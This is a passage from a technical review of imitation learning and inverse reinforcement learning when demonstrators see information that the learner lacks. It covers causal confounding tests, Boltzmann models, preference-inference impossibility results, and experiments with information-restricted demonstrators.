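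Recordings for imitation usually leave out the reward, so a learner can't maximise it directly. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. If the learner's policy produces each value of the surrogate as often as the expert's did, it earns the same reward, even if the learner has no information about which values are good. They tested this in a simulation where the surrogate was an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. The distance between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning.

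### Several actions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the test to tasks with more than one action, where a later action can make up for an earlier one that the learner could not copy properly.

For example, a driver hears a traffic report and chooses a lane. A road sign then shows the same information, and the driver takes the exit that suits the lane. Assume that the lane affects the journey only by influencing the choice of exit. A learner that has not heard the report has to choose a lane at random. If it then copies the driver's choice of exit given the lane, it treats its own guess as evidence about the traffic, which is the mistake behind latching. It can avoid this by copying the choice of exit given the sign, because its random choice of lane then has no effect on the journey.

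The sequential test starts with the last action and works backwards. With all later actions following the learner's policy, each action must either pass the single-action test or have no remaining effect on the outcome. Kumor and colleagues prove that this test is also sufficient and necessary.

The test was tried on four small graphs, with 10,000 randomly generated environments for each. When the graph passed, the policies chosen by the test came within 0.04% to 0.05% of the expert's average reward, about what sampling error would produce. Choosing the wrong inputs gave average errors of 0.13% to 0.27%. In one graph, only the sequential test found the right inputs. These errors are tiny compared with the loss of half the reward in the coin game, so a failed test is a warning about the worst case and gives little information about how well imitation typically works.

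#### Mazes and a misleading compass

The calculation is too slow for much longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found that it took over four hours for a task of 2,000 steps. They cut this to seconds by analysing a short window of steps and reusing the result, assuming that no hidden influence lasts longer than the window. They also replaced cloning with two methods that let the learner practise and estimate the long-run value of its actions.

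In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in an unseen wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing. The learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs, and the causal methods leave the compass out. A second test uses a humanoid robot, with ground tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

| Share of runs that reached the goal | Expert | Better of the two new methods | Causal cloning | Cloning with all inputs |
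|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Tagor and colleagues changed the wind and tremors between training and testing. Under the training conditions, practising learners that used every input did about as well as those that left out the misleading sensor, and sometimes better. The collapse therefore required both a hidden cause and a change in conditions. Leaving out the compass also lowers performance when the compass is fairly reliable. At the lowest level of disturbance, one older method reached the goal of the medium maze in 80.5% of runs with the compass and 76.6% without it.

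The learner in these tests never sees which way it is facing, so the strict condition for matching the expert does not hold, and the guarantee that depends on that condition doesn't explain the results. The results still support using a causal graph to decide which inputs to ignore.

### Bounds when the effects are uncertain

Ruan and colleagues ask what a learner can conclude if the recordings do not determine the effects of its actions. They study Markov decision processes, which are like POMDPs except that the agent sees the state. At each step, the expert also sees a variable, hidden from the learner, that may affect the reward, the next state or both.

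Suppose the expert chooses an action in a fraction p of its visits to some state and earns r on average when it does, with rewards between 0 and 1. The recordings contain no evidence about what the action would have earned on the other visits. If someone took it every time, its average reward would therefore lie between two limits:

p·r ≤ average reward ≤ p·r + (1 − p)

In the coin game, the expert says heads half the time and always wins, so p = ½ and r = 1. Saying heads every time must therefore earn between ½ and 1 on average, and it actually earns ½, the bottom of that range.

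This approach is called partial identification because the data narrow down the answer without settling it. Ruan and colleagues use the bounds to prove an impossibility result for cases where hidden causes may affect both rewards and next states. For any recordings in which every possibility has some chance of occurring, there is an environment that fits the recordings but in which every policy available to the learner does worse than the expert.

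If hidden causes affect only one of the two, Ruan and colleagues look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert in the worst environment the bounds allow. Their algorithms adapt generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and the learner trains to fool it. The guarantee holds only if the worst-case shortfall is zero or less. In the coin game it is ½, so the guarantee fails even though the hidden coin affects only the reward.

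In 1,000 randomly generated environments with both kinds of hidden cause, imitators consistently performed worse than the expert, in line with the theorem. The new algorithms did better than cloning and standard GAIL in two cases that each had only one kind of hidden cause. One was a driving task in which only the expert knew how slippery the road was, and the other was a simulation based on intensive-care records.

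### Using old observations as instruments

Some causes missing from the data are also unknown to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. An expert sets a profit margin using seasonal demand, which the data leave out. Operating costs, which the expert doesn't know at the time, then affect both the final price and the profit. Because high costs raise prices and lower profits, a cloned policy may wrongly learn that the expert raises prices in response to low profits.

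Economists often handle such problems with an instrumental variable, or instrument. This is a recorded variable that helps predict the input, here the current profit, but is unrelated to the hidden noise and affects the action only through the input. Shao and colleagues use the record from k steps ago. It helps predict today's profit, but if cost shocks last less than k steps, it contains no information about today's shock. Write a_t for the action at time t and h_t for the history up to then. Their method, DML-IL, looks for a policy π that satisfies

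E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The policy's errors must average zero for any given old history. The method first trains a model to generate recent histories from old ones, then trains the policy on the generated histories, which, unlike the real ones, are not correlated with the current shock.

This removes the bias caused by the noise, but policy averaging remains because the learner's history may not reveal everything the expert saw. The paper's bound on the shortfall includes a term for this uncertainty, which more data cannot remove.

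The method also assumes that the noise simply adds to the expert's intended action, and that an engineer knows k or an upper limit for it. Shao and colleagues admit that data generally can't verify k. They tested what happens when the true value is 10 and the engineer sets it too low, in the ticket task and in a simulated running task. A score of 1 is the expert's performance without noise, and 0 is that of a random policy:

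| Value of k given to the method | Running | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Setting k too high is safer than setting it too low, but it weakens the instrument because older records predict the present less well. In the ticket task with noise lasting 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as an earlier instrumental method that ignores seasonal demand. With shorter-lived noise, DML-IL did better than that method, and cloning did little better than a random policy. DML-IL also did better than both the earlier method and cloning in three simulated running tasks, where only the expert saw a changing target speed. The researchers had rescaled the recorded positions so that the history contained clues to that speed, and real recordings might not contain such clues.

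### Where does the graph come from?

Demonstrations alone can't show which causal graph is correct. The tail-light graph that fails and the one that passes differ only in the arrow from the light to the reward, and the drone data include neither variable. If the driver acts the same way in both cases, the recordings are identical, and more footage of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the graphs. A clone trained on these recordings matches the driver if the arrow is absent but may get half the reward if it is present.

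A wrong causal graph can therefore give false assurance that imitation will work. Tagor and colleagues warn that leaving out an arrow from a hidden cause to the action can lead to choosing the wrong inputs and learning a biased policy. They call learning the graph from data an important open problem.

Kumor and colleagues reply that supplying the causal structure is a "fundamental requirement" for any agent that has to draw conclusions in an environment with hidden variables. Ordinary cloning doesn't avoid this requirement. An engineer who clones an expert using every available input, and expects the copy to do as well, is assuming a causal graph with no harmful hidden causes. Drawing the graph makes that assumption explicit, so someone who knows about driving can object that the tail light is missing.

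The reply works less well for causes that nobody thinks of. An engineer can list the sensors of a simulated expert, but a person may react to an engine noise or another driver's glance without being able to say so afterwards. Camera images are also difficult, because the criterion needs a list of separate variables and an image mixes many of them together. The experiments described here used small graphs or simulations in which the researchers built the hidden causes themselves.

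A trial run can provide evidence that the recordings lack. If the clone scores much lower than the driver did, something is wrong, although the score doesn't identify the cause. A good score can mislead, however. In the maze experiments, the policies that relied on the compass did well until the wind changed.

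## What does assuming an optimal expert do to the goals a learner infers?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how a person's goals lead to their actions. If the learner assumes perfect choices, a single slip of the hand can rule out the true goal. Most researchers therefore use the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality, in which better paths are more likely but any path is possible:

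P(path) = exp(β · R(path)) / Σ exp(β · R(path′))

R(path) is the total reward along a path, and the sum runs over every path the person could have taken. β describes how reliably the person picks good paths. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to take the best path. Many papers apply the same formula to one action at a time, using each action's long-run value instead of the reward for a whole path.

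Inferring goals from behaviour can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But a learner compares the options as they appear in its own data, which may differ from what the person saw.

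### A detour in an apparently empty room

In the obstacle example, the direct route takes 10 seconds and the detour takes 14. Suppose that each second costs one unit of reward, that β = 1, and that the robot cannot detect the obstacle. The robot then expects a detour with probability

e⁻¹⁴ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018

One detour could be a lapse, but the probability of 20 lapses in a row is about 10⁻³⁵. A learner that is certain the room is empty has to infer that the person either chooses more randomly than it assumed or dislikes something about the direct route.

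If the learner keeps the reward fixed and adjusts β, the best fit for a person who detours in half of the recordings is β = 0. That value describes someone who picks routes at random, even though the person looked each time and always took the faster route.

If it keeps β fixed, it can add a dislike of the direct route worth d seconds:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(4 − d)))

When a share p of the demonstrations contain a detour and β = 1, the best-fitting dislike, in seconds, is d = 4 + ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 4 seconds if the person detours half the time and 6.2 seconds if they detour 90% of the time. If every demonstration contains a detour, a stronger dislike always fits slightly better, so only the learner's prior assumptions keep the estimate finite.

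*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats a low β as a sign that the robot's model is poor, not as a judgement about the person's rationality. In its example, a small drone flies through a room where someone is walking, and the person changes course to avoid a coffee spill that the drone's model leaves out. The drone tracks the probabilities of about ten values of β and updates them at every step. If β = 1 and β = 0.1 started out equally likely, one detour would raise the probability of the lower value to 96%. The drone then predicts a wider range of movements and plans more cautiously. This works well for a robot that only has to avoid the person, but it is less useful for learning the person's goal, because at a low β their actions contain little information about it.

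Economists reach the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose the best option, but their rewards depend partly on influences that the researcher can't see, so their choices look random to the researcher. The formula is exact if these influences add to the reward of each option, average zero, follow a Gumbel distribution and don't persist from one step to the next. The Boltzmann model can therefore allow for an expert who sees more than the learner, provided that what the expert sees behaves like noise. An obstacle that only the expert sees doesn't average zero, because it only ever makes the direct route worse, and it may stay in place for days, so the learner mistakes its effect for a preference.

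### How a false preference spreads

The false preference may do no harm in the room where the robot learned it. A robot that plans with the fitted reward always takes whichever route the person took more often. If the obstacle was there 90% of the time, the robot always detours, which is the best policy without the sensor.

Suppose the direct route crosses a tiled floor and the detour follows a carpet, so the learner assigns the 6.2-second penalty to the tiles. In a new building with nothing on the tiles, the robot goes round every tiled hall unless crossing it saves more than 6.2 seconds. An obstacle sensor won't correct this, because the robot's reward penalises the tiles themselves. The robot also makes the opposite mistake of crossing when that would save 10 seconds, even where an obstacle it cannot detect usually blocks the way.

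A cloned policy would have been less likely to carry the dislike into a building that looked different, whereas an inferred goal carries over to new settings even when it is mistaken. A learner can limit the damage by planning for several possible rewards instead of one, as a Bayesian method by Vuorio and colleagues does.

### Disliking a route or believing it is blocked

So far the learner has assumed that the person knew the room was empty. Suppose instead that the person cannot see the obstacle when choosing, and believes with probability b that it is there. The direct route then costs them 10 + 50b + d seconds on average, and

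P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(4 − 50b − d)))

Only the total 50b + d affects the person's choice. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of an obstacle and doesn't dislike the route (b = 0.2, d = 0) behaves the same as someone who is sure the route is clear but dislikes it by 10 seconds (b = 0, d = 10). With more demonstrations of the same kind, the learner can estimate the total better, but it still can't tell how much comes from belief and how much from dislike.

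A learner can still weigh the explanations if it starts with an estimate of how likely each one is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a method that suits an informed demonstrator and an uninformed observer. The method lists every combination of goal and hidden state, then multiplies each combination's weight by the probability that it would lead the demonstrator to take the next action.

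Suppose the robot begins with a 5% probability that the person dislikes the direct route by 10 seconds and, independently, a 20% probability of an obstacle, which the person can see. After one detour, with β = 1, the probabilities are:

| | Way clear | Obstacle present |
|---|---|---|
| No dislike | 5% | 75% |
| Dislikes the route | 16% | 4% |

The probability of a dislike has risen from 5% to 20%. It would have risen to 74% if the robot had been certain the way was clear.

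The effect of further detours depends on whether the obstacle can come and go. If it appears independently on each run, the probability of a dislike rises to 53% after two detours and 84% after three, because an obstacle is unlikely to appear every time. If the same obstacle may have been there throughout, the probability stays at about 20% even after 20 detours. Someone could settle the question by clearing the route and showing the person that it was clear. If the person then went straight, a strong dislike would be very unlikely.

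### Can behaviour alone ever reveal a goal?

The calculation above relied on prior probabilities and on a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's biases and errors. The learner knows the person's complete behaviour π, including what they would do in every state, and looks for a pair such that

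p(R) = π

A planner that ignores R and always produces π satisfies this for any R, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the learner follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often break ties like this by choosing the simplest explanation. That fails here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

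- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always makes the worst choice.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives an explanation of the same behaviour that is about equally simple. For example, a person who skilfully saves time could instead be explained as someone who wants to waste time and fails on every trip. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify which of a person's many actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

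In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has one particular pair of cards. She decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the cards he needs. These goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs about Bob's cards, they lead to the same action.

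To break the tie, a learner needs assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as reasonable planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observing the person in more environments isn't enough, because the unknown planner may behave differently in each. People judge one another's goals every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

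The problem can be easier than the theorem suggests when the demonstrator and the learner observe different things. If the learner can assume that the person acts sensibly on what they know, it still needs to find out what they knew. A camera at the person's eye level could show the obstacle. But the assumption that the person acts sensibly must still come from something other than their behaviour.

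### Inferring beliefs along with goals

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model a person who follows the Boltzmann rule but values each action according to their own beliefs, which may be false. The person may also give in to temptations they had planned to resist. The learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the person's beliefs, goals, noise level and impatience together.

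In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. If the learner assumes the person knew the shop was closed, it must explain the long route in some other way, such as noise or an attempt to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. If it allows for false beliefs, it can consider that the person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. What the learner infers about the person's beliefs and preferences is therefore linked. The route is evidence that the person likes noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

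Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks in their own words. For both walks, the three most common types of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed, which is close to an even split given the margin of error of seven points. Agreement between the model and human judges doesn't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

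In the noodle example, the observer knows more than the person. A robot that cannot see an obstacle has a harder task, because it has to consider that an obstacle might exist before it can infer one.

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a person's choices are nearly optimal for the world as that person imagines it. Their method first records people doing tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs about the effects of actions that best explain what they do. Knowing the goals makes it possible to distinguish mistaken beliefs from different goals. The method then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the goals of new tasks.

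A single known goal is not enough to infer what the demonstrator believes the buttons do. If every task has the same target, the recordings are consistent with someone who believes that every button leads straight to it. Using several targets rules out this explanation, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour in every task.

In a simulated grid, the demonstrator had the controls mixed up, so that the "left" button might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the right rewards, but the two-stage method succeeded. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

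Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players' choices were best explained by assuming they believed the game was slower, and its gravity weaker, than it was. The researchers used these beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose the action that would take the spacecraft there under the game's actual physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the game carried out their intentions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

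The assistance also made the spacecraft 30% slower, which might help someone with slow reactions regardless of what they believed about gravity. The study with people tested only this assistance, and Reddy and colleagues relied on simulations to test whether the method recovers a person's rewards.

An engineer could apply the same idea to the obstacle by paying the person for speed alone. If the person still took the detour, they probably believed the direct route was slower than it looked to the robot.

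### How much information might be missing?

Historical records rarely include tasks with known goals, and nobody can go back to check what the expert saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) ask how much information would have to be missing from the record for the expert's choices to be nearly optimal.

In their example, treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors check the blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the readings. A learner using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, the inferred reward for B is higher than A's by ln 3, or about 1.1, for every patient, including those who need A.

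Benac and colleagues take the doctors' competence as given. They add an unknown quantity z_n for each episode n, such as one patient's hospital stay, to represent whatever is missing from the record. They then look for the smallest quantities that make the actions fit:

minimise Σ_n ‖z_n‖, subject to Σ_{n,t} ‖a_nt − π*(z_n, x_nt)‖ ≤ ζ

Here x_nt and a_nt are the recorded observation and action at step t, π* is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and ζ is the total mismatch allowed. If every z_n is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If z_n encoded every action in the episode, it could account for any behavior.

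The size of z_n means nothing if the reward function can multiply it by an arbitrarily large number. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how it enters the reward:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) · z_{n,k,a}

All episodes share the reward r̄. Each function κ equals 1 at a point μ_k in observation space and falls towards zero further away, so z_{n,k,a} acts as a bonus or penalty for action a near that point, in episode n only. The size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of these bonuses and penalties. The paper's stated aim is to find the smallest change to the observations, but the algorithm changes the reward.

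The algorithm has two phases:

1. Set every z_n to zero and fit the shared reward to the recorded actions. A penalty keeps the estimated values of actions consistent with this reward, so that the network doesn't simply clone the behaviour.
2. Freeze the shared reward and fit the z_n, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the policy for z_n = 0 close to the one from phase 1, so improvements have to come from the z_n.

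The paper tests this on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and intensive-care records. Accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the learned policy matches. For navigation, the table includes only the places where the hidden information matters.

| Task | What the learner sees or lacks | Accuracy, phase 1 | Accuracy, phase 2 | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which decides one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
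| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which decides two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two facts, each deciding one turn | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Sees all features except one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Sees two tissue measurements and the time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Sees only the time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
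| Intensive care | Sees the time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees only the time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In navigation, the size depends on the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns. Clustering the learned z_n gave two groups in the tasks with one hidden fact and four in the task with two, matching the true combinations. The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. Given only the time, phase 1 did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and phase 2 placed large bonuses and penalties near those months.

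The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave a drug to raise blood pressure, fluids, both or neither. Adding weak predictors alongside time hardly changed the size of z, while adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. This is good evidence that the measure depends on how useful the features are, not simply on how many there are.

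The remaining 5.63 could come from clinicians' mistakes or differing habits rather than from knowledge the records omit, but the method would still attribute it to missing information. The experiments vary what the learner can see, but they don't test what happens when the expert is bad at the task. The rise in accuracy from 63% to 89% doesn't test prediction either, because the algorithm needs an episode's actions to estimate that episode's z_n. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover the missing information itself. They also compare sizes only at a fixed temperature, which corresponds to 1/β.

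A small z doesn't prove that little is missing. In the obstacle example with β = 1, each run needs an average bonus or penalty of 2.9 seconds to make the person's choice 95% likely if the obstacle is there in half of the runs. The average falls to 1.2 seconds if the obstacle is there in 90% of runs, and to zero if it is always there, because a dislike of the direct route already explains every detour. The measure can detect hidden facts that change the expert's behaviour from one episode to another, but it can miss a constant one, which may distort the inferred goal the most. Phase 2 also leaves the shared reward unchanged, so any false preference from phase 1 remains.

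### When do small errors stay small?

No model of a person is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model can lead a learner to infer either a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

In the bad case that Hong and colleagues describe, the person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the dataset, but not actions very close to them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

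The good case requires a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters θ change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as a reward grows, it can't become more attractive again. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

θ* is the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one. The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour π* and the learner's model π̃, averaged over the states the person visits.

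Their experiments support the optimistic result. In grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the power of the engines. In both settings, small divergences led to small reward errors. Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The closer the learner's model came to this policy, the smaller the reward error.

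Whether a hidden obstacle counts as a small error depends mostly on how often it changes what the person does. With β = 1 and a person who cares only about time:

| Runs with an obstacle | Divergence from the learner's model | Inferred dislike of the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | no upper limit |

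At 2%, detours are about as common as the lapses the model already allows for, so the learner infers almost no dislike. At 10%, the divergence still looks small, but the learner infers a false preference worth nearly half the time that the direct route saves.

The person in this example doesn't meet the condition, because they detour whenever the obstacle is there, however little they dislike the route. With unlimited data, the bound still holds if the learner's model meets the condition. If the learner assumes that any dislike is between 0 and 8 seconds, its model meets it with c ≈ 0.018. The bound then allows an error of up to 3.2 seconds when the obstacle is there in 10% of runs. At 50% it allows up to 12 seconds, which is more than the whole 8-second range, so it guarantees nothing.

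A rare obstacle misleads the learner more when the learner assumes the expert is closer to optimal. At β = 2, the assumed expert lapses far less often, so the learner infers a dislike of 2.9 seconds instead of 1.8 from the same detours in 10% of runs.

Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward itself because some environments greatly amplify small errors. If the robot wrongly inferred a dislike of tiles equal to 1.8 seconds per crossing, its route wouldn't change in the original room, where going straight appears to save four seconds. But in a building with 30 clear tiled crossings that each save 1.5 seconds, the robot would avoid them all and lose 45 seconds.

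## Should demonstrators be shown only what the learner will see?

An engineer who can't give the robot the person's information may be able to hide it from the person instead. In the obstacle example with p = 0.5, a person who sees the obstacle averages 12 seconds, and the robot that copies them averages 24.5. If a screen hides the obstacle and the person knows how common it is, their best choice is to detour every time. Both then average 14 seconds, which is 2 seconds slower for the person and 10.5 seconds faster for the robot.

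In *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration*, Crick, Osentoski and colleagues (2011) had people use a website to teach a robot to navigate a maze. People who saw only what the robot perceived did measurably worse at the task than people who saw more, but they were significantly better teachers.

### Driving a robot through its own camera

In the box-pushing experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, small wheeled robots clear 28 boxes from an arena 3.5 metres square by pushing them into a hole in the middle. The robots don't communicate, and each steers by a front camera with a 120-degree view, so it can't see two thirds of the directions around it.

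One practised operator used a joystick to drive a robot, which was sometimes alone and sometimes among nine others. The researchers made two versions of the training data. For one, the operator watched the whole arena, and for the other they saw only the live video from the robot's camera. Each version had 20,000 observation-action pairs, or about an hour of driving, with the same mix of situations.

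The researchers tested the trained policies on teams of 10 and 20 real robots and averaged each score over three runs. Every policy they evaluated moved boxes substantially faster after training on the camera-only demonstrations. Policy averaging may explain this, since an operator who sees the whole arena may turn the robot towards a box behind it when nothing in the robot's image gives a reason to turn.

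Matsumoto and colleagues also tripled the data to 60,000 samples while letting the operator watch the whole arena. The larger dataset helped policies trained among stationary robots when they ran in teams of 20, but did little for policies trained among moving robots. The researchers suggest that better data collection may help policies trained among moving robots more than additional data.

The experiment used real robots, but it was small. One operator gave all the demonstrations and may also have improved with practice if the camera-only recordings came later. The paper's significance tests compare training among stationary robots with training among moving ones, not the operator's two views.

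The operator and the robot also got different information from the camera feed. The policy received about one second of past images, shrunk to 96 by 72 pixels. An operator who saw a box ten seconds ago can remember it and turn back, but the policy has no record of the box.

### Planners that have to search

An engineer can control a demonstrator's information much more exactly when the demonstrator is a program. *Racing the Clock* compares planners as teachers for a navigation model that must find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it can in a limited number of steps. The model receives an instruction, a countdown and video from its own camera.

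One planner has the location of every target and only has to choose an efficient route. The other has a record of which rooms it has seen and how they connect. It uses records from other buildings to estimate what an unentered room contains, but must enter to check. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each planner's demonstrations, using the same buildings, step limits and number of examples for both. They tested both copies in 10 new simulated buildings, with 100 episodes at each step limit. The table gives the average share of reachable targets found.

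| Steps allowed | Planner that knows every target | Its student | Planner that has to search | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 91.6% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100.0% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 65.5% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

The planner that knew the targets' locations outperformed the one that didn't, but its student did worse at every step limit. With 150 steps, knowing the locations doubled the planner's score, but its student found 28.3% of the targets, the same as the original model.

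The students' scores have 95% confidence intervals of about seven points either way, and the two students' intervals overlap at every limit, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. However, both students faced the same episodes, and the same student always scored higher. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the countdown from both students' training.

The two planners differ both in their information and in their options, since one chooses among objects and the other among rooms. To separate these effects, the researchers propose two more planners: one that chooses among rooms but is given their contents, and one that chooses among objects but has information only about those already seen.

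A third planner in the study heads for unexplored space without estimating what it might find there. Its student found 68.5% of targets in 2,000 steps, more than the student of the fully informed planner, but did slightly worse at all three shorter step limits. Taking information away from a teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a better student, because the teacher also has to search well.

#### Appointments and future calls

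*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call one at a time, and a receptionist must book each with one of four doctors or turn them away. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 if they are urgent and 50 if they are routine. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good receptionist keeps some appointments free for them.

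Suppose one appointment is left, a routine patient is on the phone, and there is an even chance that an urgent patient will call later. An expert who knows the future keeps the appointment free only if the urgent call is coming, for an average penalty of 25. A learner that copies this expert without knowing the future keeps it free at random half the time. The learner's average penalty is 75, compared with 50 for always keeping the appointment free.

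Gawas and colleagues compared three kinds of expert program. The first knows every future call. The second makes a single estimate of the future and plans as if it were certain. The third samples several possible futures and chooses the action with the lowest average cost across them. Each expert labelled about 400,000 decisions from 4,000 simulated booking sessions. The researchers trained a small neural network to copy each expert and tested it on 1,000 new sessions.

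| Expert | Learner's average cost | Urgent patients the learner turned away | Cost after training with DAgger | Training time without DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every future call | 2,137 | 15.0% | 1,957 | 0.5 hours |
| Plans for one estimated future | 1,962 | 11.4% | 1,943 | 1 hour |
| Plans for 5 sampled futures | 1,758 | 7.7% | 1,748 | 3.8 hours |
| Plans for 30 sampled futures | 1,679 | 6.0% | 1,674 | 23.7 hours |

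The expert that knew the future had an average cost of 1,299, about 840 less than the network that copied it. The expert with 30 sampled futures averaged 1,647, and its copy averaged only about 30 more. DAgger reduced the first network's cost by 8.5%, but that network still did much worse than those that copied experts with sampled futures.

Less than half of the improvement came from removing the expert's knowledge of the future. The learner's cost fell by about 175 when the expert had to rely on one estimate of the future instead of knowing it. It fell by another 283 when the expert considered 30 possible futures, although this expert knew no more about the actual future than the one with a single estimate. A demonstrator who has lost information also needs to plan for what they don't know. That planning took a day of computing here, and a person may need practice to do it.

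Gawas and colleagues tested only one scheduling problem, and they point out that it may favour experts that plan for uncertainty, because the most important patients call last.

### Blindfolded demonstrators

In the examples so far, the better demonstrators were denied information that the learner would also lack. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) instead hid from demonstrators information that the learner would still receive.

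In their main experiment, a person steers a robot arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. The arm starts 10 centimetres above the hole, turned by a random angle, and the person watches through two cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software covers the hole in the live video, so the person cannot see which way to turn the peg and has to try different angles until it goes in.

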